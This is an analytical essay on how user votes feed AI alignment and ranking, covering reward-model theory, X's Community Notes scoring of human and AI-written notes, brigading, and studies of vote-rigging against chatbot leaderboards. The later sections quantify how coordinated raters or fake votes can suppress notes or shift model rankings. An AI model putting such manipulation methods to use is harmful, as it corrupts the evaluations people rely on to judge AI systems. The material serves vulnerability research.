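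Their remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response, so that a wide range indicates disagreement. They tested it on data that mixed ratings for helpfulness with ratings for harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, a standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. Scoring each answer by the low end of its predicted range reduced this to 13%, while accuracy on ordinary questions fell only from 68% to 66%. This approach is cautious, but it can also penalise an answer that is merely controversial.

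In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved that the standard way of training a reward model can violate two basic requirements when the reward is linear, meaning that a response's score is a weighted sum of its features. The first requirement, Pareto optimality, is that if everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred one should rank higher. The second, pairwise majority consistency, is that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model can produce that ranking, then training should result in it.

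A linear reward model can contradict a unanimous preference because it has to use one set of weights for every comparison. Weights that fit many other comparisons well can put a unanimous pair in the wrong order if this lowers overall accuracy only slightly. A model that could score each response freely would never make this error. Later work that Halpern and colleagues cite extends the result for linear models to more complex reward models.

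The theorem shows that such failures are possible but doesn't establish how often they happen. Ge and colleagues designed a rule for linear rewards that meets both requirements, based on the number of majority contests each response wins. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes a more practical algorithm that produces fewer violations than the standard linear model but doesn't eliminate them.

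### How much welfare a voting rule can lose

Comparisons give indirect evidence of how strongly users prefer an answer if people choose more consistently when they care more. The usual model is Bradley–Terry, in which a user picks the better of two answers with probability σ(βd). Here σ is the logistic function, d is the difference in how much the user values the two answers (on a scale from 0 to 1), and β measures how reliably people choose. With β = 5, a user picks the better answer 99% of the time if the difference is 1, and 62% of the time if it is 0.1.

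Even unlimited comparisons can fail to show which answer is best on average. Suppose 20% of users value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0, while 80% value A at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. When A is compared with another answer, the first group picks A 99% of the time and the second group picks it 38% of the time, so A wins about half its comparisons. The other answers also beat each other half the time, so the results don't distinguish A from the rest, even though its average value is 0.2 and theirs is 0.08.

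Gölz and colleagues use a similar construction to show how much any rule can lose. They define distortion as the average value of the best possible policy divided by the average value of the policy a method produces, in the worst case. If each user makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

This is about 1.1 for β = 1 and 2.5 for β = 5. The Borda count has a worse guarantee, but no worse than the square of this value, which is 6.4 for β = 5. Developers usually also require the trained model to stay close to the original one. With that requirement, the worst case for standard reward-model training grows exponentially with β.

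A different method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the best possible guarantee in both settings. It uses a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in more than half of comparisons. In the election with 23 users, it would use version B for 64% of answers, A for 27% and C, the Borda winner, for only 9%. This randomness suits matters of taste but is much less attractive when one of the answers is unsafe.

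All these figures are worst cases. The exponential loss arises when the answers people compared differ greatly from those the original model usually gives. A company that collects ratings on its current model's own answers should have a smaller mismatch than one that reuses old comparisons. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, focuses on this mismatch. It analyses a version of standard training that limits extreme rewards, and defends it as "a decent utilitarian aligner". Haghtalab co-wrote both papers.

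Collecting more detailed feedback may help more than choosing a better rule for combining votes. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per person is never enough to work out how preferences vary across the population, but under some conditions two are. A developer could then pursue any welfare goal, including protecting the worst-off. For thumbs votes, a simple equivalent would be a follow-up question about how serious the problem was.

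### Making honesty the best policy

Once ratings record intensity, users have a reason to exaggerate. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two raters. In chatbot terms, one rater cares only about detail and the other only about warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on each quality, while B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warmth. If both raters are honest, A wins by 1 to 0.75. If the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as the second likes it, their warmth scores cancel out and B wins by 0.75 to 0.5.

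A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, with k raters, any strategyproof method can achieve only 1/k of the best possible total welfare in the worst case, or 1% with 100 raters. Their proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that a strategyproof method must either follow one fixed rater or choose between two fixed options. Either may lead to a terrible outcome for most raters.

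Using a median gives much better results. The method estimates how much each rater cares about each quality, takes the median for each quality separately, and allows for uncertainty in the estimates. Raters then have little to gain from lying, and with enough raters and data the outcome approaches the best possible one. The proof assumes that the developer can adjust every quality independently, for example making answers warmer without making them less detailed. It also requires many labels from each identifiable rater, whereas most chatbot users vote rarely or never.

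Thumbs votes limit exaggeration more simply, by not recording how strongly people feel. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that, in their model, voting separately on each decision is strategyproof if the system records only which option each person prefers. But a company needs to know how strongly people feel to protect a badly harmed minority. It therefore can't make votes both fully sensitive to intensity and immune to exaggeration, and may do better to check claims of serious harm by reading the conversations. Organised groups are a bigger threat than individuals, since one person with one vote has little influence.

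### Are users voting on a shared policy at all?

Much of this theory assumes that people are trying to influence a group decision. A user who gives a thumbs-down because a recipe failed is reporting an experience, not voting on how the chatbot should answer everyone else. On this view, the company is trying to measure users' experiences, and users have no reason to lie. The jury theorem and the statistics of sampling would then matter much more than Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

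Many votes, especially those about factual errors, can fairly be described as imperfect readings of one truth. Ge and colleagues accept treating ratings this way when there is a truth to find, but argue that people also have legitimate differences in values. A thumbs vote doesn't show whether it reflects a factual judgement or a difference in values. In the eBay study, users also disagreed about whether they were rating one item or the whole feature.

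Even when users report honestly, the company must decide how to combine their reports. In the Pell Grant example, every student could truthfully report their own experience, and the low-income students would still lose because of how the company combines the reports. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes this point about training on pooled labels from unrepresentative contractors, which optimises "an implicit aggregation rule, not society's preferences". Users may also start treating their ratings as votes rather than reports once they learn how the ratings are used. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats raters as strategic as soon as they understand the rule.

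Another reply is that users needn't share one policy, because a chatbot can give different people different answers. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) developed a method that learns from one comparison per user and extends Gölz and colleagues' guarantee to every group the company names in advance, even if the groups overlap. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, using simulated comparisons. For the worst-served group, the best single mix of coffees would have been 28% better than the result of ordinary Nash learning, but only 8% better than that of their method.

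Personalisation would solve the calorie problem if the chatbot knew which users were recovering from eating disorders. Many users would rather not reveal that, and the privacy objection would apply again if a company tried to infer it. Brodkey and colleagues show that personalisation doesn't improve the worst case if the information a company has about its users is unrelated to what they want. Halpern and colleagues add that personalisation can reinforce people's existing views and narrow the information they see.

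Some decisions can't be personalized because they affect people other than the user. Wojtowicz and colleagues study examples such as allocating kidneys and distributing donated food, where a choice that suits one person is a loss to another. A similar problem arises when a user asks a chatbot for help with a cruel message about a colleague, because the user may give the answer a thumbs-up but the colleague has no vote.

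## What happens when publication requires agreement between users who usually disagree?

Community Notes on X was the first large system to use a bridging rule to decide what the public sees. A volunteer's note appears under a misleading post if "enough contributors from different points of view" find it helpful, according to X's help page. AI systems now write many of the notes, so users' ratings decide whether the public sees an AI's work. X publishes the notes, the ratings and the scoring code, so outside researchers can study this rule in far more detail than they can study any chatbot's thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes.

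A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The scoring program uses these ratings to label each note "helpful", "not helpful" or "needs more ratings", and only notes labelled "helpful" appear under the post.

### How the model separates helpfulness from viewpoint

The program infers contributors' viewpoints from the way they rate, using a model that *Birdwatch* (2022) introduced under the programme's original name. The model predicts each rating as

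overall mean + rater leniency + note helpfulness + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

It fits all these numbers together so that the predicted ratings come as close as possible to the actual ones. Two people who keep giving opposite ratings to the same notes end up with viewpoint numbers of opposite sign. The model multiplies the rater's viewpoint number by the note's, which raises the predicted rating if the signs match and lowers it if they differ. A note's helpfulness score is the part of its ratings that neither lenient raters nor a shared viewpoint can explain. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) explains that in practice the viewpoint number closely follows politics, with negative values for left-leaning raters and positive values for right-leaning ones.

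Suppose every left-leaning rater has a viewpoint of −1, every right-leaning rater has a viewpoint of +1, and the overall mean and the rater's leniency add up to 0.3 for everyone. Two notes each get ten ratings, eight "helpful" and two "not helpful".

| | "Helpful" from the left | "Helpful" from the right | Approval | Helpfulness score | Note viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 0.5 | 0 |
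| Note B | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 80% | 0.2 | −0.5 |

For note B, the model predicts 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for left-leaning raters and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for right-leaning ones, which matches their ratings exactly. Its score is 0.2, which is the midpoint between the two sides' average ratings (0.5) minus the 0.3 that any note would get. If 800 left-leaning raters had approved of note B instead of eight, its approval would be almost 100%, but its score would still be 0.2.

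The rule does not give either side a veto. If everyone on the left and half of those on the right find a note helpful, it has a midpoint of 0.75 and a score of 0.45, which is enough for publication.

### The tests a note has to pass

According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), a note gains helpful status if it has a helpfulness score of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint score between −0.5 and 0.5, and meets some further minimums. It then keeps that status unless its helpfulness score falls below 0.39. This margin of 0.01 stops notes from appearing and disappearing with tiny changes in the score, but X refits the model every hour, and a few new ratings can easily move a score by more than that.

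According to the Community Notes guide, X therefore makes all notes wait at least 30 minutes to collect more ratings, and a second model can extend the wait to 180 minutes if it predicts that a note will lose its status. One sign it uses is a burst of ratings. The second model can only delay a note, because the main score still determines the outcome.

Another test concerns accuracy. Raters can tag a note "incorrect", and the program estimates how likely each rater is to use that tag. If the tag is more common than expected among raters who were unlikely to use it, the note needs a higher score to be published or can't be published at all.

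The rules for rejecting a note also require agreement. In February 2025, Community Notes (2025) added a rule that marks a note "not helpful" if at least three raters from each side have rated it, neither side's average is above 0.4, and the midpoint of the two averages is at most 0.3. A note with averages of 0.1 and 0.4 would be rejected, but one with averages of 0 and 0.6 would not, even though the midpoint is 0.3, because one side mostly likes it. A note that one side loves and the other hates can therefore meet neither the rules for publication nor those for rejection, and stay in "needs more ratings" however many ratings it gets.

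The last filter compares a note's ordinary score with one based on population-sampled ratings, which come from randomly invited contributors. Community Notes introduced it to make manipulation harder. According to an index of X's documentation, the filter keeps a note hidden if it has at least eight such ratings, with at least two from each side, and the score they produce is at most 0.3 and more than 0.15 below the ordinary score. A note with an ordinary score of 0.40 would fail only if the random raters' score was below 0.25, so moderate differences between volunteers and the random sample don't trigger the filter. It also doesn't apply to notes with fewer than eight invited ratings.

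### Why most notes stay undecided

X publishes about 9% of all notes, Laprevotte reports. One reason is that the model pulls every score towards zero until enough ratings arrive. Laprevotte calculates that this has the same effect as giving each note about nine imaginary ratings with no sign of helpfulness, much like the imaginary votes in a Bayesian average. If k is the number of real ratings, and r is their average after subtracting the overall mean, leniency and the effect of viewpoint, the score is

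r × k / (k + 8.97)

The table shows how high r must be for the score to reach 0.40.

| Real ratings | Average needed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.12 |
| 10 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 0.58 |
| 36 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.44 |

A note with only five ratings is practically impossible to publish, because a rating can't be higher than 1. Note A has an r of 0.5, so its score after ten ratings is 0.26, and it needs 36 equally good ratings before it can appear.

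A favourable rating can block publication. Suppose note A has 36 ratings and a score of 0.4003. The next rater is generous, with an expected rating of 0.7 for a typical note, and marks note A "helpful". That adds only 0.3 to the total, less than the 0.40 average required for publication, and the score falls to 0.398. This is a form of the no-show paradox, since the supporter would have helped the note more by not rating it.

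Staff who run the programme confirm the shortage of ratings. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report that a note in effect needs about ten ratings to be labelled helpful and five to be labelled not helpful. In June 2026, 54% of undecided notes had fewer than ten ratings.

Waiting for more ratings seldom settles whether an undecided note is published. Laprevotte examined 529,847 undecided notes that had passed every test except the 0.40 threshold. About a third had averages high enough that they would have been published if they had received more ratings like the earlier ones. But among the older notes in this group, 44% received no more ratings from established contributors after the first day, and 69% received none after the third day.

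Laprevotte proposes publishing a note when the evidence for it is at least as strong as the evidence for several notes that X has already published. The comparison covers support, opposition, the number of raters and the number of strongly partisan raters, separately for each side. Because it uses totals rather than averages, a supportive rating can never count against a note. In a replay of 857,256 notes, the rule published 75% of the notes that X had published and 35,945 others. Randomly invited raters graded the additions about as highly as the notes that only X had published, which is good evidence that the 0.40 threshold holds back many acceptable notes. But a replay can't show how contributors would have behaved under a different rule, and for notes published under both rules, the median time saved was only 0.9 hours.

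### Late corrections and divisive claims

Estimates of the delay differ partly because they measure from different starting points. In R Street's seven-month study, the median time from the writing of a note to its first verdict was about six hours, and one note in ten took roughly 45 hours. *The trust consensus paradox*, a study by ISD, a think tank that researches disinformation, measured from the misleading post and found a median of more than 15 hours. Laprevotte gives an average of 26 hours.

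These delays remove much of the benefit. In earlier studies that Laprevotte cites, notes reduced resharing by 45% to 62%, but about 80% of a post's engagement had already happened by the time a note appeared. If resharing follows the same pattern as engagement, a note that halves later resharing prevents only about a tenth of the total.

Many posts never get a visible correction. From 2021 to the start of 2025, 13.55% of the posts for which contributors proposed notes ended up with a helpful one, according to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025). Some posts don't need a note, so this figure doesn't show how many falsehoods went uncorrected. The paper also cites a study in which 74% of the accurate notes written for misleading posts never appeared.

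Divisive claims are a particular problem for a bridging rule. If everyone on one side finds a correction helpful but only 20% of the other side does, the midpoint is 0.6 and the score in the toy model is 0.3, which is too low for publication even with unlimited ratings. The score is the same whether the opponents have spotted a flaw in the note or believe the false claim. ISD found that accurate, well-sourced notes about politically charged events often went unpublished. In R Street's data, 5.7% of human-written notes on politics reached "helpful" status, compared with 11.2% of those on celebrities and entertainment.

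Published notes seem to be reliable, at least on some subjects. Miller and colleagues cite a study that rated 97% of the COVID-19 vaccine notes it examined as entirely accurate. The rule is therefore much better at keeping bad notes hidden than at getting good ones shown. That may be sensible for a label that millions of people will see, but it is a weakness in a system meant to catch as many errors as possible.

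To speed up the process, X has tested early previews of notes that have strong support from both sides, and since late 2025 a second scoring model has been able to publish notes with fewer ratings. Meta, which adopted X's algorithm for Facebook, Instagram and Threads in 2025, has similar difficulties. Laprevotte reports that Meta published only 6% of proposed notes and judged the system too slow and too open to manipulation to extend to more countries.

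### Do users prefer notes written by AI?

In September 2025, X began accepting notes from AI writers, which are programs that outside developers connect to Community Notes. X labels these notes as AI-generated, and they have to pass the same tests as human notes. R Street examined 31,464 AI notes written by 24 accounts between September 2025 and March 2026. It found that 18.0% of the AI notes were judged helpful, compared with 8.9% of human notes. Excluding notes that received no verdict, 88.8% of AI notes and 68.5% of human notes were judged helpful.

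AI notes did well under the rule, but these figures can't show that AI would write a better note than a person on the same post. AI writers could choose only from posts on which users had requested a note, whereas people could write about any post. The AI notes may have done better partly because their readers already wanted a correction.

R Street also estimates that about 6,200 more AI notes would have been rated helpful if raters had reviewed the 7,040 that lacked ratings. The estimate assumes that these notes would have been rated helpful as often as those that received verdicts. There is reason to doubt this because, as Miller and colleagues point out, contributors can decline to rate notes that they don't find helpful.

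From November 2025 to January 2026, Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer, which produced 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. They compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people. In the raw figures, 18.02% of the human notes reached helpful status, compared with 13.07% of the AI notes.

Timing probably explains much of that reversal. The AI could write a note only after enough users had flagged a post, and on posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. The typical human note received 51 ratings, compared with 22 for the typical AI note. A note with 51 ratings needs an average of about 0.47 to reach the threshold, while a note with 22 needs 0.56.

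To remove this handicap, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then scored slightly higher, averaging 0.21 against 0.18 for the human notes. Slightly more of them also reached helpful status, but that difference could easily have been chance. When one person had rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the two ratings were equal 71% of the time, the AI note did better 15.8% of the time, and the human note did better 13.2% of the time.

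The advantage of AI-written notes also depended on the rater's politics. In a statistical model of all the ratings, it was about 0.10 on the 0-to-1 scale for politically central raters. The advantage calculated from the published coefficients is about the same for a clearly left-leaning rater (viewpoint −0.5), but only about 0.01 for a right-leaning rater (+0.5). Since the bridging rule requires support from both sides, the average advantage overstates how much AI authorship helps a note get published.

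The study tested one AI writer, which the researchers built themselves, and measured approval rather than accuracy. The AI notes cited somewhat more reputable sources than the human notes, which suggests that raters were not responding to style alone. Both studies found that raters often considered AI notes unnecessary, and some of the AI notes corrected jokes as if they were serious claims. In Li and Bakker's comparison of notes on the same posts, raters who had some criticism chose "note not needed" for 36.6% of AI notes and 25.7% of human ones.

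By June 2026, X's own Community Writer, the largest of the AI writers, was producing 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those rated helpful, according to Miller and colleagues. Its notes were about 1.6 times as likely to be rated helpful as notes from all other writers, human and AI. AI helped raise the daily number of helpful notes by 86% in about a year. Of the posts with a helpful note, 42% had only AI notes and 30% had only human ones.

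Miller and colleagues take the first of these figures as a sign that contributors saw no need to write an alternative. People may instead have stopped trying because the AI usually wrote a note first. R Street found that human output stayed fairly steady up to March 2026, which is evidence against displacement in that period, but AI wrote a much smaller share of notes then. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* raises a separate concern that a handful of operators now influence which languages and topics get corrections. Rating doesn't fill gaps in coverage, because raters can only approve or reject notes that have already been written.

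### How ratings limit and delete AI notes

Community Notes also pools ratings by writer and uses them to limit how many notes an AI writer may publish each day. A new AI writer must first pass automatic checks on its 50 latest drafts. After that, its limit depends on its hit rate, which is the number of helpful notes minus the number of not-helpful ones, divided by all its notes. An established writer with a hit rate of 10% may publish up to 50 notes a day, and one with 20% may publish up to 500, although the limit can't rise too quickly. One version of the calculation leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, to avoid penalising writers for choosing obscure posts.

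X also has an emergency rule that cuts a writer's limit to five notes a day if three of its last five verdicts are "not helpful", and to two if eight of the last ten are. If a writer's verdicts are independent and 88.8% of them are favourable, as for the AI notes in R Street's study, the chance that at least three of any five are unfavourable is about 1.2%. For a writer at the human success rate of 68.5%, it is about 18%. Because X applies the rule repeatedly, a good writer will occasionally have its limit cut by bad luck, but it can recover as new verdicts arrive. The harm from a false alarm is small, which justifies acting on only five verdicts.

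The Community Writer also deletes its own notes. Every 60 seconds, a program counts the latest ratings from the left, centre and right and predicts whether each note will become helpful. It can delete a note after three or four ratings if its prediction has very high confidence, or after five on weaker evidence. This saves contributors' time and helps explain how the writer produced 52% of helpful notes while using 22% of all ratings. But later raters can't rescue a good note that has been deleted. Early deletion also keeps failures out of the usual statistics, because many notes are gone before they can become "not helpful". Miller and colleagues allow for this by counting deleted notes as low-quality outcomes.

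If a note still hasn't been rated helpful after one hour, and again after three hours, the same writer drafts a replacement and checks whether it differs meaningfully from the original. In June 2026 it drafted revisions for 35,993 posts but submitted new notes for only 1,363. Of those 1,363 posts, 78 (5.7%) gained a helpful note, compared with 7.9% to 10.5% for the writer's first attempts. This suggests that a second attempt seldom helps when the main problem is a lack of ratings. The lower rate doesn't prove that revising made notes worse, because the posts left for revision were probably harder.

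### Collaborative Notes

Collaborative Notes, which X introduced in February 2026, give users more say in a rerun by letting contributors tell the AI what to change. At first only X's "top writers" could request one, but X later allowed contributors with a somewhat shorter record of successful notes to do so too.

X discloses the general procedure for revising a note, but not how many suggestions or downvotes start a revision. In its announcement, quoted by Engadget, X says that the system decides whether a new version is "a meaningful improvement". According to De and colleagues, the system replaces a not-helpful note fairly easily, but sets a very high bar for changing a helpful one unless the note turns out to be inaccurate. It also considers whether the story has changed. A "not helpful" verdict is therefore the clearest trigger for a revision, but not the only possible one.

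The check relies on an AI's prediction that a revision is better, and only new ratings can show whether users agree. De and colleagues sorted 10,458 suggestions by type and found that 40% challenged a claim, 21% argued about whether the post needed a note under the programme's policies, and 16% asked for more context. The system adopted 38% of suggestions that criticised sources, 4% of those that objected to using AI at all, and 1% of those that expressed value judgements. Contributors can therefore correct the AI's facts much more easily than they can get it to withdraw.

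On average, the final version of a note scored higher than the first. When the system adopted a suggestion that challenged a claim, the next version scored about 0.085 higher than it otherwise would have, a fifth of the way to the publication threshold. This analysis covers only 285 revisions because it required scores for both versions.

Some of the measured improvement may be an artefact. The system is more likely to replace notes with bad scores, and some of those scores are bad by chance, so the next version would tend to score higher even if the text were no better. The imaginary ratings add to this effect because they keep a new note with few ratings close to zero, while the rejected note it replaces can have a score below zero. A fairer test would randomly show some raters the old version and others the new one.

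Even with the revisions, only 1.8% of collaborative notes became helpful, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human notes in the same period. The collaborative notes may deal with harder cases, because 76.5% of the posts they addressed had no other note. The greater problem is that the typical collaborative note had only five raters across all its versions, too few for publication under the formula above, however much they liked it. Of the people who rated a first version, 41% rated the second and 22% rated the fifth.

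Each rerun makes this shortage worse, since the new text has to overcome the nine imaginary ratings again. De and colleagues suggest carrying over some of the old evidence. If people who rated both versions preferred the new one by a certain amount, the system could use that difference to estimate how the other raters would have changed their ratings. This is a reasonable compromise between discarding old votes and treating them as votes on the new text, but it depends on returning raters being similar to the rest, and the raters of collaborative notes are already more polarised and more experienced than usual.

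### Could the rule work for private chats?

The model works only if many people rate the same text and also rate other texts in common. Only one person can rate a private chatbot answer, so nine imaginary ratings would outweigh the one real rating and keep the answer's score at 0.10 or less. The company also couldn't tell which users normally disagree, because no two users rate the same answer.

Low voting rates are another obstacle. Community Notes ignores raters until they have made at least ten ratings, according to its *Contributor scores*, and Meta has the same minimum. At the 0.6% voting rate in Google's study of a coding assistant, a typical user would read about 1,700 answers before casting ten votes.

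A company could avoid these problems by inviting a panel of random users to rate the model's answers to, say, 500 common questions on divisive subjects, with one answer per question. Collecting forty ratings per answer would take 2,000 people rating ten answers each. Note A would pass with that many ratings. The company could then study the low-scoring answers and change the model, though it would have to repeat the exercise for each new version. The panel would test the model's general behaviour but would not approve each answer before a user sees it.

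Requiring this agreement before showing an answer would make little sense in a private chat. When X holds back a note, the post stays as it was, but a chatbot user needs an answer at once and can't wait 26 hours for strangers to agree on it. An answer can also be good without pleasing both sides, as when someone asks for a vegan recipe and gets one that meat-eaters wouldn't like.

A bridging rule would be most dangerous if a company applied it to complaints. Suppose a chatbot gives bad advice about a disease that mainly affects one group, and only members of that group recognise the error. The model could treat their thumbs-downs as a difference in viewpoint and leave the answer's helpfulness score almost unchanged. A complaint about harm should therefore be able to trigger a review even if it comes from only one side. The rule is better suited to text that a company shows to everyone, such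 as an AI summary above search results. Many people rate the same words, and the company can leave the text out until enough of them agree.

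## Can a small organised group steer the result?

Brigading, or organised voting by a group that wants to move a score, takes few people when few others vote. Suppose 20,000 people see a shared answer and 0.1% of them vote. If 18 of those 20 votes are thumbs-ups, approval is 90%. Six more thumbs-downs reduce it to 18 out of 26, or 69%. If the operator withdraws answers with less than 70% approval, six people, or 0.03% of the readers, are enough to get this one withdrawn.

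In general, if an answer has u upvotes out of n votes and the threshold is t, a group must add more than u/t − n downvotes to push it below the threshold. The table shows the same answer at other voting rates.

| Share of readers who vote | Votes | Thumbs-ups | Extra downvotes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20 | 18 | 6 |
| 1% | 200 | 180 | 58 |
| 10% | 2,000 | 1,800 | 572 |
| 100% | 20,000 | 18,000 | 5,715 |

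The group always needs roughly 29% as many votes as everyone else has cast, so the number it needs falls in proportion to the voting rate.

Statistical caution about small samples helps only a little. Adding ten imaginary votes at 80% approval, as in the earlier Bayesian average, raises the number of downvotes needed from six to eight. The sequential test's limit of at most one false trigger per 80 good answers holds only if people vote independently. Four people who agree to downvote a new answer as soon as it appears will trigger the test every time. A rerun then resets the count to zero, so the same four can do it again.

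Approval ratings based on more votes are harder to shift. Lowering a model version's approval from 90% to 89% takes 1,124 extra downvotes if it has 100,000 votes, but only three are needed for a topic with 200 votes and the same starting approval. An A/B test adds some protection because random assignment splits the group about evenly between the two versions. That protection fails if members can recognise the version they want to hurt.

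### A call for downvotes on Telegram

In March 2025 an X account called Shadow of Ezra claimed that Jacqueline Kennedy had used "vitamin B" as code for methamphetamine. A Community Notes contributor proposed a corrective note the same day, and it reached "helpful" status about three hours later. Shadow of Ezra then asked the more than 160,000 subscribers to its Telegram channel to rate the note "not helpful". After about a day the note went back to "needs more ratings". CJR's *Get Noted* (2025), an investigation by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, describes this case and at least twenty similar calls by Shadow of Ezra and a second channel.

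The investigation shows that people organise to remove corrections, but not that this campaign succeeded. Notes often disappear without any known campaign. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) followed 43,782 notes that X displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024, and 30.2% of them later lost their "helpful" status. Notes on political posts and on posts by accounts with many followers were more likely to disappear, so the Kennedy note may have been at higher risk than the average note. Only registered contributors can rate notes, and nobody has established how many of the channel's subscribers were contributors or acted on the request.

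The Tow Center reports the outcome only for the Kennedy note, and the outcomes of the other twenty calls would be better evidence. If all twenty notes had been on display, and each had an independent 30% chance of disappearing anyway, about six would be expected to disappear without any campaign. The chance of ten or more disappearing would be less than 5%.

Displaying a note also provokes opposition. Chuai and colleagues found that the number of ratings jumped by 39% as soon as a note appeared, and that raters who usually disagreed with its author became more negative. These raters cast only 7.9% of the ratings in the four hours before and after display. When the researchers removed this group's ratings from after display and reran the algorithm, the scores of the notes that had disappeared rose substantially. A small minority can therefore have a large effect, but the data can't show whether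 its members were coordinating or simply disagreed with the notes.

### Simulated attacks on Community Notes

A simulation avoids this difficulty because the researchers decide which raters are honest. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, researchers at Indiana University ran X's published code on 20,000 invented notes and 10,750 invented raters. They gave each note a true level of helpfulness and spread the ratings across notes and raters as unevenly as real ratings are.

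The algorithm made many mistakes even when every rater was honest. In the most favourable conditions, 30% to 40% of helpful notes stayed hidden, and a similar share of published notes fell short of the standard. More than 80% of helpful notes stayed hidden when raters differed greatly in leniency, and nearly 80% of published notes fell short when the notes were highly polarised. In a smaller test where all 2,000 raters rated all 2,000 notes, only 1.3% of helpful notes stayed hidden. Missing ratings probably explain much of the gap, although the smaller test also used a narrower range of note quality.

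The researchers then added "bad raters", who deliberately, but without coordinating, marked down notes they recognised as helpful. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, every note the system published was unhelpful. X's algorithm normally ignores people whose ratings match the final verdict less than two-thirds of the time. Above about 12%, the bad raters changed so many verdicts that their ratings began to match often enough, and the algorithm stopped ignoring them.

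In another test, the bad raters marked down only helpful notes with a particular political slant. When they made up 20% of all raters, they suppressed every helpful note of that slant and had almost no effect on the others. If honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side, as few as 5% bad raters could suppress nine in ten of the targeted notes. The share of targeted notes that the system published fell from about 20% to 1%. A platform could look for such a drop if it could classify the notes' slant correctly.

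These percentages would represent large groups on X. The data behind the simulation included 1.15 million raters, so 12% would be about 138,000 people and 5% about 58,000. But the simulation spread raters across notes at random, whereas a real group can concentrate on one note and would need far fewer people. The simulation is therefore better evidence about the slow capture of a whole system than about a campaign like the one on Telegram.

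The honest-rater results may also sound worse than they are, because the researchers counted a published note as an error if its true score was even slightly below the cut-off. In the favourable conditions without bad raters, published notes were on average only about 1% less helpful than those a perfect algorithm would have chosen. But when 25% of raters were bad and coordinated, the published notes of the targeted slant were 55% less helpful.

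In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) tested the core of the Community Notes formula on X's data from January 2025. Among notes with at least ten ratings and a score below the median, fewer than ten coordinated ratings per note could have lifted up to 10.7% over the publication threshold. None of the notes that the formula had scored low enough to reject could be lifted with so few ratings. The researchers put the cost at about $30 per note, nearly all of it for ten accounts with verified phone numbers. Most of the team work or have worked on Community Notes at X, so they know the system in detail but also have an interest in how its defences look.

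Neither study tested the full production system. X also looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes in the same way, and can discard their ratings. It recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side, and compares the ordinary score with one based on invited raters' ratings. According to Laprevotte, X has also tightened its rating thresholds. The Indiana researchers used code from June 2025, before X added its second scoring model, so the breaking points they found may not apply to today's system.

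Most of these safeguards can only keep a note hidden, so they make it harder to publish a bad note but do little to protect a good note that a group wants to remove, which was the aim on Telegram. The main exception is the search for accounts that act together, which can remove hostile ratings as well as friendly ones.

### Public AI leaderboards

Public leaderboards such as LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, also use votes to rank AI models. Visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Companies advertise their positions, and the rankings can influence customers and investors, so changing them can be profitable.

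Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, used an offline copy of the leaderboard with about 1.7 million real votes and found that roughly a thousand hostile votes could change the order of the top models. Moving the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 votes, while lifting the lowest-ranked model in the study by four places took only 381. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, also worked with about 1.7 million votes and found that hundreds of new votes could improve a model's rank.

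A small group can steer the result partly because the gaps between models are narrow. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that removing 0.003% of the votes, or three in every 100,000, can change the order at the top. The researchers added no fake votes, but they looked for the most influential votes to remove. Losing the same number at random would usually matter much less.

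Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of manipulation in *Leaderboard Hacking*, using a public set of about 100,000 votes covering 55 models. The largest effects were rises of 15 to 20 places from single forms of manipulation and 45 places from a combination. Some forms added up to 10,000 votes or comparisons, about a tenth of the total, while another added models instead. The 45-place rise combined added models with up to 10,000 added comparisons. Adding fewer than 2,000 votes alone was enough for a rise of two or three places. Models just below a cluster of close rivals were the easiest to move.

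The number of votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the leaderboard. LMArena's main text leaderboard has more than five million votes, so it is much harder to manipulate than the site's coding and search leaderboards, which have around 100,000. Fleisig and colleagues did not try to manipulate a live leaderboard, and Huang and colleagues quote Chatbot Arena's operators as saying in January 2025 that they knew of no real attempts. These studies measure how vulnerable the rankings are and do not show that anyone has exploited them.

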